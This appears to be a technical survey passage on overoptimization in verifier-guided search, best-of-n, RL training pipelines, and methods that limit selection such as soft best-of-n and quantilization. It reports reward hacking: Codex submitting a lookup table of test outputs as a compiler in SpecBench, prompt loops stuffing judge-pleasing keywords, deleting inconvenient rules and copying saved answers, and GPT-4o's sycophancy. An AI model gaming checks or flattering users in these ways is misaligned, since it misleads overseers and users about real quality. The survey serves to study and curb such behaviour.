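The decline on easy problems looks like overoptimization. Beam search selected some solutions that repeated steps containing almost no information and others that stopped after one or two steps. On an easy problem, most of the base policy's attempts are already sound, so the reward model's correct judgments can improve the results only a little, while further selection can still amplify its mistakes. Best-of-n used the same reward model without declining, probably because it selects less strongly. It chooses once, whereas a stepwise search can add KL divergence with each choice.

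Looking ahead before choosing a candidate generally did worse than the other methods for the same total amount of generated text. In this variant, the system wrote up to three further steps from each candidate and scored the result to better estimate the candidate's prospects. Picking the better of beam search and best-of-n for each level of difficulty was more useful, and nearly matched best-of-n while using as little as a quarter of the computation. Snell and colleagues note that two other groups have since reproduced their main findings with open models.

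### When the search discards every good path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the largest losses on hard problems. This seems to contradict Snell's result, but the two studies measured different things. Snell and colleagues graded only the system's final answer, while Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was right (pass@k).

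The experiments covered two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two scorers, a step-level reward model and one that estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. On school-level problems, search with the step-level reward model scored over 20 points higher than ordinary sampling when each method finished one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On competition problems, search with the second scorer fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

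Beam search's deficit grew with problem difficulty. For DeepSeekMath with the second scorer, it was 3 points on the easiest competition problems and 24 on the hardest. It reached 33 points on the hardest problems when the training data contained no problems that hard. The comparison also favors beam search, which generated about eight times as much text as ordinary sampling because the system drew eight candidates for every path it kept.

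As in the reinforcement learning experiments of Yue and colleagues, selection improved single answers but reduced variety. More solutions still raised pass@k, though more slowly, so this isn't overoptimization. Better evidence of harm comes from runs that always kept eight paths but drew more candidates at each step, which makes selection stricter. Drawing more candidates didn't raise the share of problems solved, and sometimes lowered it.

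Yu and colleagues traced the failures by completing the partial solutions several times to see which could still lead to a right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the candidates at some step included at least one that could, but the scorer ranked it too low to survive. The rest failed because no good candidate was available at some step. Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised the share of steps at which a good one survived by 2 to 12 percentage points. The researchers measured this one step at a time and didn't test whether it improved whole searches.

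### A formula for the useful beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on how many candidates a search should consider at each step. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is right and that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The scorer adds independent noise to every candidate, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The right candidate's noise averages zero, but the best of the n − 1 wrong ones gets a lift of roughly σ · √(2 ln(n − 1)), the usual inflation of a winner's score. On average, the right candidate stays ahead as long as

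Δ > σ · √(2 ln(n − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In their experiments, a beam of width k extends each of its k paths in k ways, which gives k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore √n̂, rounded down. The last two columns of this table follow from the same assumptions and give the chance of choosing the right candidate from a pool of the maximum size:

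| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width | Choosing by score | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 76% | 50% |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 | 70% | 6% |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 | 69% | 1% |

The limit is very sensitive to the scorer's quality. Reducing its noise by less than a quarter, which raises Δ/σ from 2.33 to 3, increases the useful pool from 16 candidates to 91.

Dalal and colleagues' assumptions don't support their claim that search is expected to make results worse beyond this limit. At the limit, the scorer still picks the right candidate about 70% of the time. Even with Δ/σ = 1 and 16 candidates, six times the supposed maximum, it succeeds 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Its success rate falls as the pool grows only because their model assumes one right candidate however many the system draws. If a quarter of the base policy's continuations were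 right, a pool of 16 would contain about four. The formula is more useful as a cautious estimate of how far a scorer can be trusted. Dalal and colleagues themselves call the limit conservative and accept that wider beams may still help.

### Two scorers with the same beam search

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, with low perplexity earning a high score. The other was a step-level reward model trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at each beam width:

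| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral | reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

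With the reward model as the scorer, a beam width of 4 added 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity, it made no difference for Qwen and lowered the other two models' scores by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The contrast between the scorers is convincing because it appears in all three models. The losses with perplexity are less certain. Llama's standard errors are 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so its drop of 5.4 points could be partly chance.

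If the losses are real, independent noise doesn't explain them, because it can remove the benefit of selection but can't make selection harmful. Selecting by perplexity would have to favor some feature that is correlated with wrong answers.

For each of 25 questions that Mistral got right without search and wrong at width 4, the wrong solution had the better perplexity score. This is weak evidence about the scorer, because search will usually find a better-scoring solution whether or not it is right. The margins between candidates are more informative. On biology questions, the two best candidates were less than 0.1 points apart in 44% of selections, which suggests that perplexity often barely distinguished them.

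The experiment doesn't test the formula's numbers, because the team didn't measure Δ or σ. The useful widths of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the reward model are inferred from the results. The team tried no beams wider than 4, because one subject at that width took about a week on a single graphics processor, so we don't know at what width the reward model stops helping. Sixteen candidates per step is also far fewer than the 256 that Snell and colleagues reached. The practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions and to improve the scorer before widening the beam.

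### Coding agents that search over whole programs

Coding agents can search in a similar way, where each step is a complete program. The agent writes a version, runs the tests and revises it, and an outer program decides which version to revise next. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately, but not a second set that checks the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check sorting records into groups, while a hidden test might join two tables, group the result and filter it. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

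Zhao and colleagues compared three search strategies:

- Linear revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also follows one line of revisions, but returns the version with the best visible score.
- AIDE builds a tree of versions and can branch from any of them, usually continuing from the one with the best visible score.

Almost every combination of agent and strategy came close to a perfect visible score, but none of the strategies reliably had the smallest gap. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of about 43 to 48 points with all three. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest with AIDE. Linear never picks a version by its score, so if the outer search caused most of the gap, Linear should have done clearly better. (The agent itself still revises its code in response to the visible tests under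 every strategy.)

The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code started fairly small and rose in later steps, and the largest gaps often grew too. In an earlier study by the same team, included in the paper as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the program's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of training a full model with it. The visible score had improved without any improvement in the hidden score on 26% of tasks after 10 steps and on 58% after 100. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a task counts only once the agent has improved its visible score, and more steps give it more chances to do so. The figures don't show that the hidden scores fell.

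The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide to the gap, with an R² of 0.21.

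### Selection pressure or incompetence?

The gap that Zhao and colleagues call a measure of reward hacking would exist even without selection. Suppose each feature of a program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Tests of single features then pass 95% of the time, and tests that need five features at once pass 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, which is a gap of 18 points.

Zhao and colleagues got a similar figure from a real program, a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude had written under human supervision, using a public set of compiler tests. They ran it on the tests for their own C compiler task, where about half of the hidden tests came from that public set. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, something its original tests had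 never checked. The visible tests had played no part in the compiler's development, so selection on them can't have caused the gap. The median gap for agents using AIDE on the same task was 55 points, but those agents worked alone and for only a few hours, so the difference between the two gaps isn't a measure of selection.

Other results suggest a lack of skill. Deliberate exploits were rare, and weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones despite similar visible scores. In a typical failure, an agent wrote separate code for each database command, and the parts couldn't share information. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

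Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work when the work counted toward its score. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed.

The effect of selection is clearest when a search produces two programs and the scorer picks the worse one. In one AIDE run on the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler and instead looked up results in a 2,900-line table, which Codex had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it, which raised the proxy score by 44 points and lowered the true score by 43. Comparing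 the chosen program with the rejected ones in every run would separate the effect of the outer search from the agent's lack of skill, which the average gap can't do.

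## Observations of working pipelines

Model developers seldom publish the candidates they reject, so outsiders can't compare them with the ones selected. Some developers do publish how many attempts they scored and how they used the scores. From this, readers can tell that a step selects, and sometimes how strongly. They can rarely tell how much of the pipeline's total selection comes from that step, because measuring that requires a second run with only that step removed.

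### Four training recipes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on problems with checkable answers, and R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) and *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describe smaller projects.

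| Model | Attempts per prompt | Length of reinforcement learning | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 16 | 10,400 steps of 32 prompts | Weight 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 8, by a smaller model, to filter prompts | 750 steps, later extended to 2,300 | None |
| NebulaExp-8B | 5 | 53,000 prompts | Kept |
| Leum-VL | 8 | 150 steps of 390 prompts | None |

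Training R1-Zero took 16 × 32 × 10,400, or 5.3 million, rollouts. Leum-VL took 468,000, and NebulaExp took 265,000 for each pass through its prompts. These counts measure how much scoring each team did, not how far the scores moved the policy.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Under the formula for raising a pass rate, any method would need at least 0.96 nats of KL divergence on those problems to achieve this. If all the problems were equally hard, nine draws from the starting policy and a perfect checker would match the trained model's accuracy. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the effective n is at least nine and probably much higher. The actual KL divergence could be many times the minimum, but DeepSeek's description of the training doesn't include it.

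### Filtering the training data

DeepSeek and the Olmo team also selected answers for supervised training. For R1, DeepSeek sampled "multiple responses" per prompt from an earlier checkpoint and kept the correct ones, which produced about 600,000 examples. For one set of programming problems, the Olmo team sampled up to 16 answers per prompt from another company's model and kept those that passed software tests.

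The number of draws matters less here than in best-of-n. A team that keeps every correct answer is training towards the source model's distribution restricted to correct answers. If the model passes a problem with probability a, that target is log(1/a) nats from the model's original distribution, whether the team drew 16 answers or 64. Extra draws mainly affect which problems get into the data. At a 1% pass rate, 16 attempts find a correct answer 15% of the time and 64 attempts do so 47% of the time. An outsider would need the pass rates to calculate the strength of this step, but DeepSeek's account of the data includes neither those nor the number of draws.

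Prompt filtering selects training problems rather than answers. The Olmo team had its 7-billion-parameter model attempt each reinforcement learning problem eight times and dropped any problem it solved more than 62.5% of the time. The NebulaExp team removed problems that its model always or never solved. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same grade, so both filters make each attempt more useful.

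Larger groups help for the same reason. On a problem with a 10% pass rate, five attempts all fail 59% of the time, and ten all fail 35%. The NebulaExp team got its best results with ten attempts per prompt, but training took 70% longer, so it settled for five.

### Keeping, dropping or resetting the KL penalty

Developers disagree on whether the penalty is worth having. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute used a weight of 0.1 for its previous 32-billion-parameter model. It removed the penalty for Olmo 3, saying that this allows freer updates and didn't lead to overoptimization or instability. The NebulaExp team found that the penalty wasn't critical but kept it.

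The Olmo team did see overoptimization in narrower runs. When it trained a model only to follow precise formatting instructions, the model's scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell as its scores on the trained skill rose. In the same experiment, training on a mixture of tasks avoided this. The team's confidence in dropping the penalty may therefore depend on having several scorers that check different things.

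DeepSeek's KL penalty weight of 0.001 barely restrains the policy. Taken at face value, it subtracts a thousandth of a point per nat, so an answer that earns one extra point would justify a move of up to 1,000 nats. GRPO also rescales scores within each group, so the exact ratio varies. Replacing the reference every 400 steps divides the run into 26 stretches, which loosens the restraint further. If each stretch shifted a bell curve of scores by 0.1 nats in the same direction, the final policy would be 26² × 0.1 ≈ 68 nats from the original.

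The Leum-VL team published a measured KL divergence, which most developers leave out. It stayed below 0.3 nats over 150 steps with no penalty, but the sentence reporting this leaves unclear whether the figure is per answer or per token. If it is per answer, the policy moved less than best-of-3 would have moved it (0.43 nats). If it is per token, a 100-token answer could be 30 nats away, far beyond the practical reach of best-of-n. The per-token reading is quite possible because the team's training loss averages over tokens.

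DeepSeek seems to have worried more about the scorer than about the distance. It used no learned reward model for reasoning problems because it had found such models easy to exploit in large-scale training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice, made to avoid a reward model's noise. For general questions, which have no checker, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness scorer on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared.

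R1's last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400. DeepSeek had seen the helpfulness reward rise during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is direct evidence that selection caused harm in a working pipeline. Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness, though, so the answers might have become more helpful even as the model got worse at programming.

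### How developers choose the final checkpoint

The Olmo team trained its supervised model at several learning rates, picked the best checkpoints on a test suite, and then asked them informal "vibe-test" questions. The final version is a weighted average of two checkpoints. The team chose its DPO checkpoint with similar tests. The 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run stopped at 2,300 steps because of limited compute, while scores were still improving.

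The published results come from the same suite, so choosing among many candidates probably inflated them somewhat. The team's noise measurements suggest the inflation is modest. Across repeated evaluations, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.5 on AIME 2024. Picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints on one of these tests would inflate the score on that test by at most 3.2 points for GPQA and 1.2 for AIME.

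Zhang and colleagues, whose Qwen3-4B runs gave the effective n of 3.5, report that they kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which was at step 460. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps, levelled off at 50% to 54% after about step 150, and was 50.3% at the chosen checkpoint. The last 300 steps therefore seem to have given the team more candidates of similar quality rather than a clearly better policy.

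*Olmo 3* also contains a rare comparison in which developers removed one step at a time. They took a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised training and tested it with and without DPO, and with and without 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. These are the average scores over ten tests:

| Starting point | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
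| Supervised training and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, which is nearly the sum of their separate gains. DPO's gain is slightly larger. Each average comes from one evaluation, and the noise on the individual tests implies an error of about 0.2 points, before allowing for differences between training runs. The DPO step was unusual because no scorer judged individual answers. Instead, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one.

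An average can hide a trade-off. In the 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 34.4 to 47.6 after 750 steps and to 68.1 after 2,300. Over the same steps, AlpacaEval scores fell from 78.6 to 74.2 and then to 69.1. The drop in AlpacaEval could be overoptimization, or the model could have become better at what the training emphasized while its chat style got worse. We can't tell which from the table of averages, which also leaves out data filtering and checkpoint choice.

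### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its scores matter commercially, and developers can use them to choose what to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the one for images. Google had ten. (Several members of the research team work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site.)

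This is best-of-n applied to whole models. The voters' choice of one model from 27 carries at most 4.8 bits of information, but as with the coin-toss training runs, that doesn't limit how much the choice can change what users see.

To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. On the site's scale, a 17-point lead corresponds to winning only about 52% of comparisons, and a 38-point lead to about 55%.

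The identical copies let us estimate how much of the advantage is luck. If their published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 22 points too high on average. Any advantage beyond that would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are harder to interpret. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in their main text, but about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary of the same simulation. The first gain requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second requires about 65. The 38-point gap between the two real variants fits the lower standard deviation better, although one pair is very little evidence.

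The public data aren't enough to calculate Meta's actual gain. The researchers could count the private variants but couldn't see their final scores, and the site didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one available to the public.

Training on Arena data may matter more than choosing among variants. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Against a fixed opponent, that gain equals about 200 points on the Arena scale. A language model judges Arena-Hard, so the gain might have been smaller with human voters. Private testing also supplies Arena data. The researchers' own share of collected prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

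### How separate changes combined in GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 included changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each looked beneficial. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In a made-up example, a flattering answer loses 0.3 points on the main signal and gains 0.5 on users' ratings. If ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery loses 0.14 points overall. If they have 40%, it gains 0.02 points. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to ratings would therefore pass when tested separately, but together they reward flattery. With a KL penalty as weak as DeepSeek's 0.001, ideal training would turn even that small gain into an increase in the odds of flattery by a factor of exp(0.02/0.001), or about 500 million.

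OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone than about sycophancy. The company had recognized the problem by the Sunday after the launch. That night it changed the system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

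The quick fix suggests that a few lines of instructions could offset much of what training had selected for. However, OpenAI does not give the reward weights or the rates of flattery before and after the new prompt. It also does not describe a version retrained with the other changes but without the user ratings. The account therefore shows that both the ratings and the launch decision favoured flattery, but not how much each change contributed.

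### Prompt loops in production

*LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running automatic prompt search for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. As in GEPA, a language model diagnoses failures and rewrites the instructions. In most of these tasks, another language model judges at least part of the result.

One judge checked whether a system's explanation matched a human reviewer's. The search exploited this judge's preference for certain keywords by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi reports that the system was no more precise at finding defects than before, but gives no precision figures. The two percentages also can't come from the same set of cases, because each suite has fewer than 20. At that size, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no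 number out of 13 gives 80.0%. The exploit is clear from the text of the prompt, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Other failures had nothing to do with a judge's taste:

- A rewrite replaced a code-review judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable to the scoring program, which silently gave every codebase a 3 out of 5. Because human ratings clustered near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the empty rubric.
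- An import error had marked some contracts as compliant when they weren't. The system correctly flagged missing tax clauses, lost points for it, and the search deleted the tax rules from the prompt.
- Systems with access to files found saved answers from earlier tests and copied them. On one suite this raised the score from 68.1% to 100%.

A mistake in one test case exposed the copying. To pass that case, the system had to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do, so a perfect score was evidence of cheating.

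Wahi also used prompt search to improve the code-review judge. The judge's ratings matched the reference ratings on 12 of the 15 code directories in the tuning set (80%). With the same prompt, they matched on 28 of all 54 directories (51.9%). If the same 12 tuning directories matched again in the full run, only 16 of the other 39 did (41%).

Overfitting to the tuning set is the natural explanation for the drop, but the labels also differed. Senior engineers rated 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39. If the engineers' 15 were the tuning set, as seems likely, some of the drop may come from errors in the model's ratings. The original prompt matched the ratings on 25 of the 54 directories, three fewer than the final prompt.

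The loops sometimes worked as intended. On the largest suite, one round of search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence of general improvement. The result is encouraging, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more passes.

Across about fifty iterations on ten suites, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. A language model reviewer had approved six of these, but they lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count includes only detectable failures, so it would omit an exploit that raised the pass rate without breaking a rule, as the keyword passage did.

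Scoring uses most of the tokens in such a loop. In one round on the largest suite, running the tests took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, rewriting the prompt and reviewing the change took about 15,000.

### What Google tells users of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that improves programs by having language models write variations and keeping those that score well. Users supply the scorer, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns them that the search may exploit it. The search may find inputs that trigger rounding errors, or use test data that has leaked into the program. If the score is a weighted sum of several goals, the search may improve one and ignore the rest, much as happened with the combined rewards in the GPT-4o example.

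The recommended checks include hiding the scoring code from the model, blocking commands that reach outside the program, and confirming that nothing changed outside the section the model may edit. They also include running each program twice on the same input, in case it scored well by chance, and distrusting any program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably stored the answers. The final check, after the search, is to test the winners on new data.

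Different exploits get past different checks. In SpecBench, Codex submitted a table of stored results as a compiler. Repeating a test wouldn't have exposed it, because the table would give the same output each time, but new test programs did. Hiding the scoring code wouldn't have stopped Wahi's keyword passage, because the search could still use the grades to find text that the judge scored highly.

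Google Cloud gives no figures for how often users meet these problems or how well the remedies work. It advises users whose search ignores a constraint to raise the penalty substantially and, if that fails, to state that violations make a solution invalid. The SocioHack experiments give some reason to doubt that raising the penalty will help much, because larger penalties barely reduced the number of loopholes found.

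## Trials of ways to limit selection

Tougher penalties in the scoring rules change what the scorer rewards, but a search can then find another gap in the rules. Other limits keep the scorer the same and restrict how far a step can optimize for its scores. Some cap how much more likely any one answer can become, some limit how far the trained policy can move from the base policy, and some limit how often a search can use a test.

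### Capping the number of draws

For best-of-n, the simplest limit is a small n, which caps both the KL divergence and how much more likely any answer can become. (For beam search the matching limit is a cap on the width, for which Dalal and colleagues' formula gives a cautious value.)

A small n protects against rare scoring errors that barely affect measured accuracy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the scorer is exact except on 0.25% of the base policy's answers, which it scores 1 when they deserve 0. Its root-mean-square error is √0.0025 = 0.05, which looks very good. Best-of-16 has a 4% chance of drawing at least one of these overrated answers, while best-of-1,000 has a 92% chance.

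Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold. They also show that no selection method can fully avoid the effects of a scorer's errors. If the best answers make up 1 in 400 of the base policy's outputs and the scorer's error is 0.05, every method has some case where it falls at least 0.25 short of the best answers' score, however many samples it draws.

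The right cap depends on errors that the developer can't see. A cap also does little to prevent harm from common errors. In Wahi's example with five outputs, scorer B overrated the most common output, and best-of-8 was enough to bring the true score down to zero.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores:

chance of picking answer i = exp(score_i/T) / Σ_j exp(score_j/T)

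The temperature T sets the strength of selection. As T approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. When T is very large, all n answers are equally likely to be chosen, so the output follows the base policy. As n grows with T fixed, the output approaches the tilted policy, and T acts as the weight on the KL penalty.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds how fast soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as n grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most log(1 + sinh²(1/(2T))/n). At T = 0.5 and n = 16, this is 0.08 nats, so 16 draws are enough to approximate the tilted policy well. At T = 0.1 and the same n, the bound is 5.8 nats, and lowering it to 0.1 nats would take about 52,000 draws.

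For limiting selection, the distance from the base policy matters more. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores run from 0 to R,

KL ≤ log [ n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−R/T)) ]

The same limit follows from the range of the weights. The largest possible weight is exp(R/T) and the smallest is 1, so any one candidate's chance of being picked is at most exp(R/T)/(exp(R/T) + n − 1). Multiplying this by n gives the largest factor by which the method can raise any answer's probability, and the logarithm of that factor is the bound. With R = 1 and T = 0.5, no answer can become more than 5.3 times as likely with 16 draws, or more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely with any number of draws. If the base policy writes an exploit once in a million answers, best-of-1,000 can raise that rate to almost 1 in 1,000, but soft best-of-1,000 can raise it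 only to about 7 in a million.

The same cap also limits how often good answers are selected. If a tenth of the base policy's answers are right and a perfect scorer gives them 1 and the others 0, soft selection at T = 0.5 never raises accuracy above 45%, while best-of-n approaches 100% as n grows.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, which is how far the average true score falls short of the best possible:

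regret ≤ √ε · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R · √(½ · log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + T · log C_true

C_true is one divided by the base policy's probability of the truly best answers, and C_proxy is the same for the answers the scorer ranks highest. The error measure ε is an average squared error that gives more weight to the scorer's worst mistakes as the temperature T falls. The three terms account for the scorer's errors, drawing too few answers, and picking at random. Lowering T shrinks the last term but raises the first, so an intermediate value can give the lowest bound.

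The bound is too loose to be useful for setting T in practice. With both C values at 20, ε at 0.01, 16 draws, T = 0.1 and scores from 0 to 1, it comes to 2.4, although regret can't exceed 1. A small test used a one-billion-parameter model, prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a language model judge for the true score. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the drop.

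### Finding the turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, a method whose only setting is μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. If a share v of the base model's answers score lower than a given answer, the method multiplies that answer's probability by (1 + μv) · exp(μ(v − 1)). No answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely.

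If the score is the rank itself, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest KL divergence possible for the same average score. With an average of four draws, it is 0.49 nats from the base model and wins 77% of comparisons with a fresh answer, while best-of-4 is 0.64 nats away and wins 80%. Ordinary best-of-n was already close to the smallest possible divergence, so the main benefit of Best-of-Poisson is finer control, because μ, which sets the average number of draws, doesn't have to be a whole number.

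Their second proposal, HedgeTune, chooses the setting. It needs a calibration set of answers with both proxy and true scores. Writing true(v) for the average true score at rank v, best-of-n has an average true score of ∫₀¹ true(v) · n · vⁿ⁻¹ dv. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of this average is zero:

∫₀¹ true(v) · (1 + n · log v) · vⁿ⁻¹ dv = 0

For soft best-of-n, the condition is that proxy rank and true score are uncorrelated among the selected answers.

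Khalaf and colleagues say that the average true score can have at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. They read its shape from how the true score changes at the two ends of the proxy's ranking:

| True score near the lowest ranks | True score near the highest ranks | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Keeps improving |
| Rising | Falling | Improves, then gets worse |
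| Falling | Rising | Gets worse, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | Keeps getting worse |

The claim is too general. Suppose answers have a true score of 1 if their proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average true score of best-of-n is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at about n = 45, and rises again to 63% at n = 1,000. The proof goes wrong by applying a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The claim does hold if the true score has at most one turning point along the proxy's ranking. Even then, the peak can lie below n = 1, so that every extra draw lowers the average true score.

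The experiments showed the usual rise and fall in true score. In an artificial case, the proxy was wrong only on the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 draws upwards, soft best-of-n at the best temperature achieved a true score roughly 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. Another experiment used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. One reward model supplied the true scores, and small models trained to imitate it served as proxies. Tuning found the peak when there was one. When the proxy conflicted with the true score throughout, the best setting was no selection.

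HedgeTune requires true scores that the developer can trust. It also finds one setting for the average prompt, although the turning point may differ from prompt to prompt.

### Quantilization

Quantilization samples at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's answers. With q = 0.1, a system could draw 160 answers, rank them by score and pick one of the best 16 at random. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a 2016 paper by Taylor.

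Its guarantee follows from how little it changes each probability. An answer in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other answer disappears. If harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ_top (p_base(y)/q) · harm(y) ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the base policy

If the base policy causes a certain harm once in 100,000 answers, quantilization with q = 1% causes it at most once in 1,000. This holds for any scorer, even one that ranks the harmful answers first.

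Quantilization gives the same distribution as redrawing answers from the base model until one scores in the top fraction q. When quantilization and best-of-10 can each make an answer at most ten times as likely as it is under the base model, quantilization beats a fresh base answer 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10, but has a higher KL divergence from the base model.

For Wahi's five outputs, whether quantilization helps depends on the scorer and on q. With scorer A, which overrates two rare outputs, quantilization with q = 0.2 has a true score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for best-of-8. At q = 0.01 it selects only the overrated outputs, and its true score falls to 0.25. With scorer B, the top fifth consists entirely of the common bad output, so the true score is 0. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the base policy already writes that output half the time.

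The guarantee is therefore only as good as the base policy. It also weakens quickly if the system selects at each step instead of ranking complete answers. Keeping the top tenth at each of 24 steps allows up to a 10²⁴-fold increase, while keeping the top tenth of complete answers limits the increase to tenfold.

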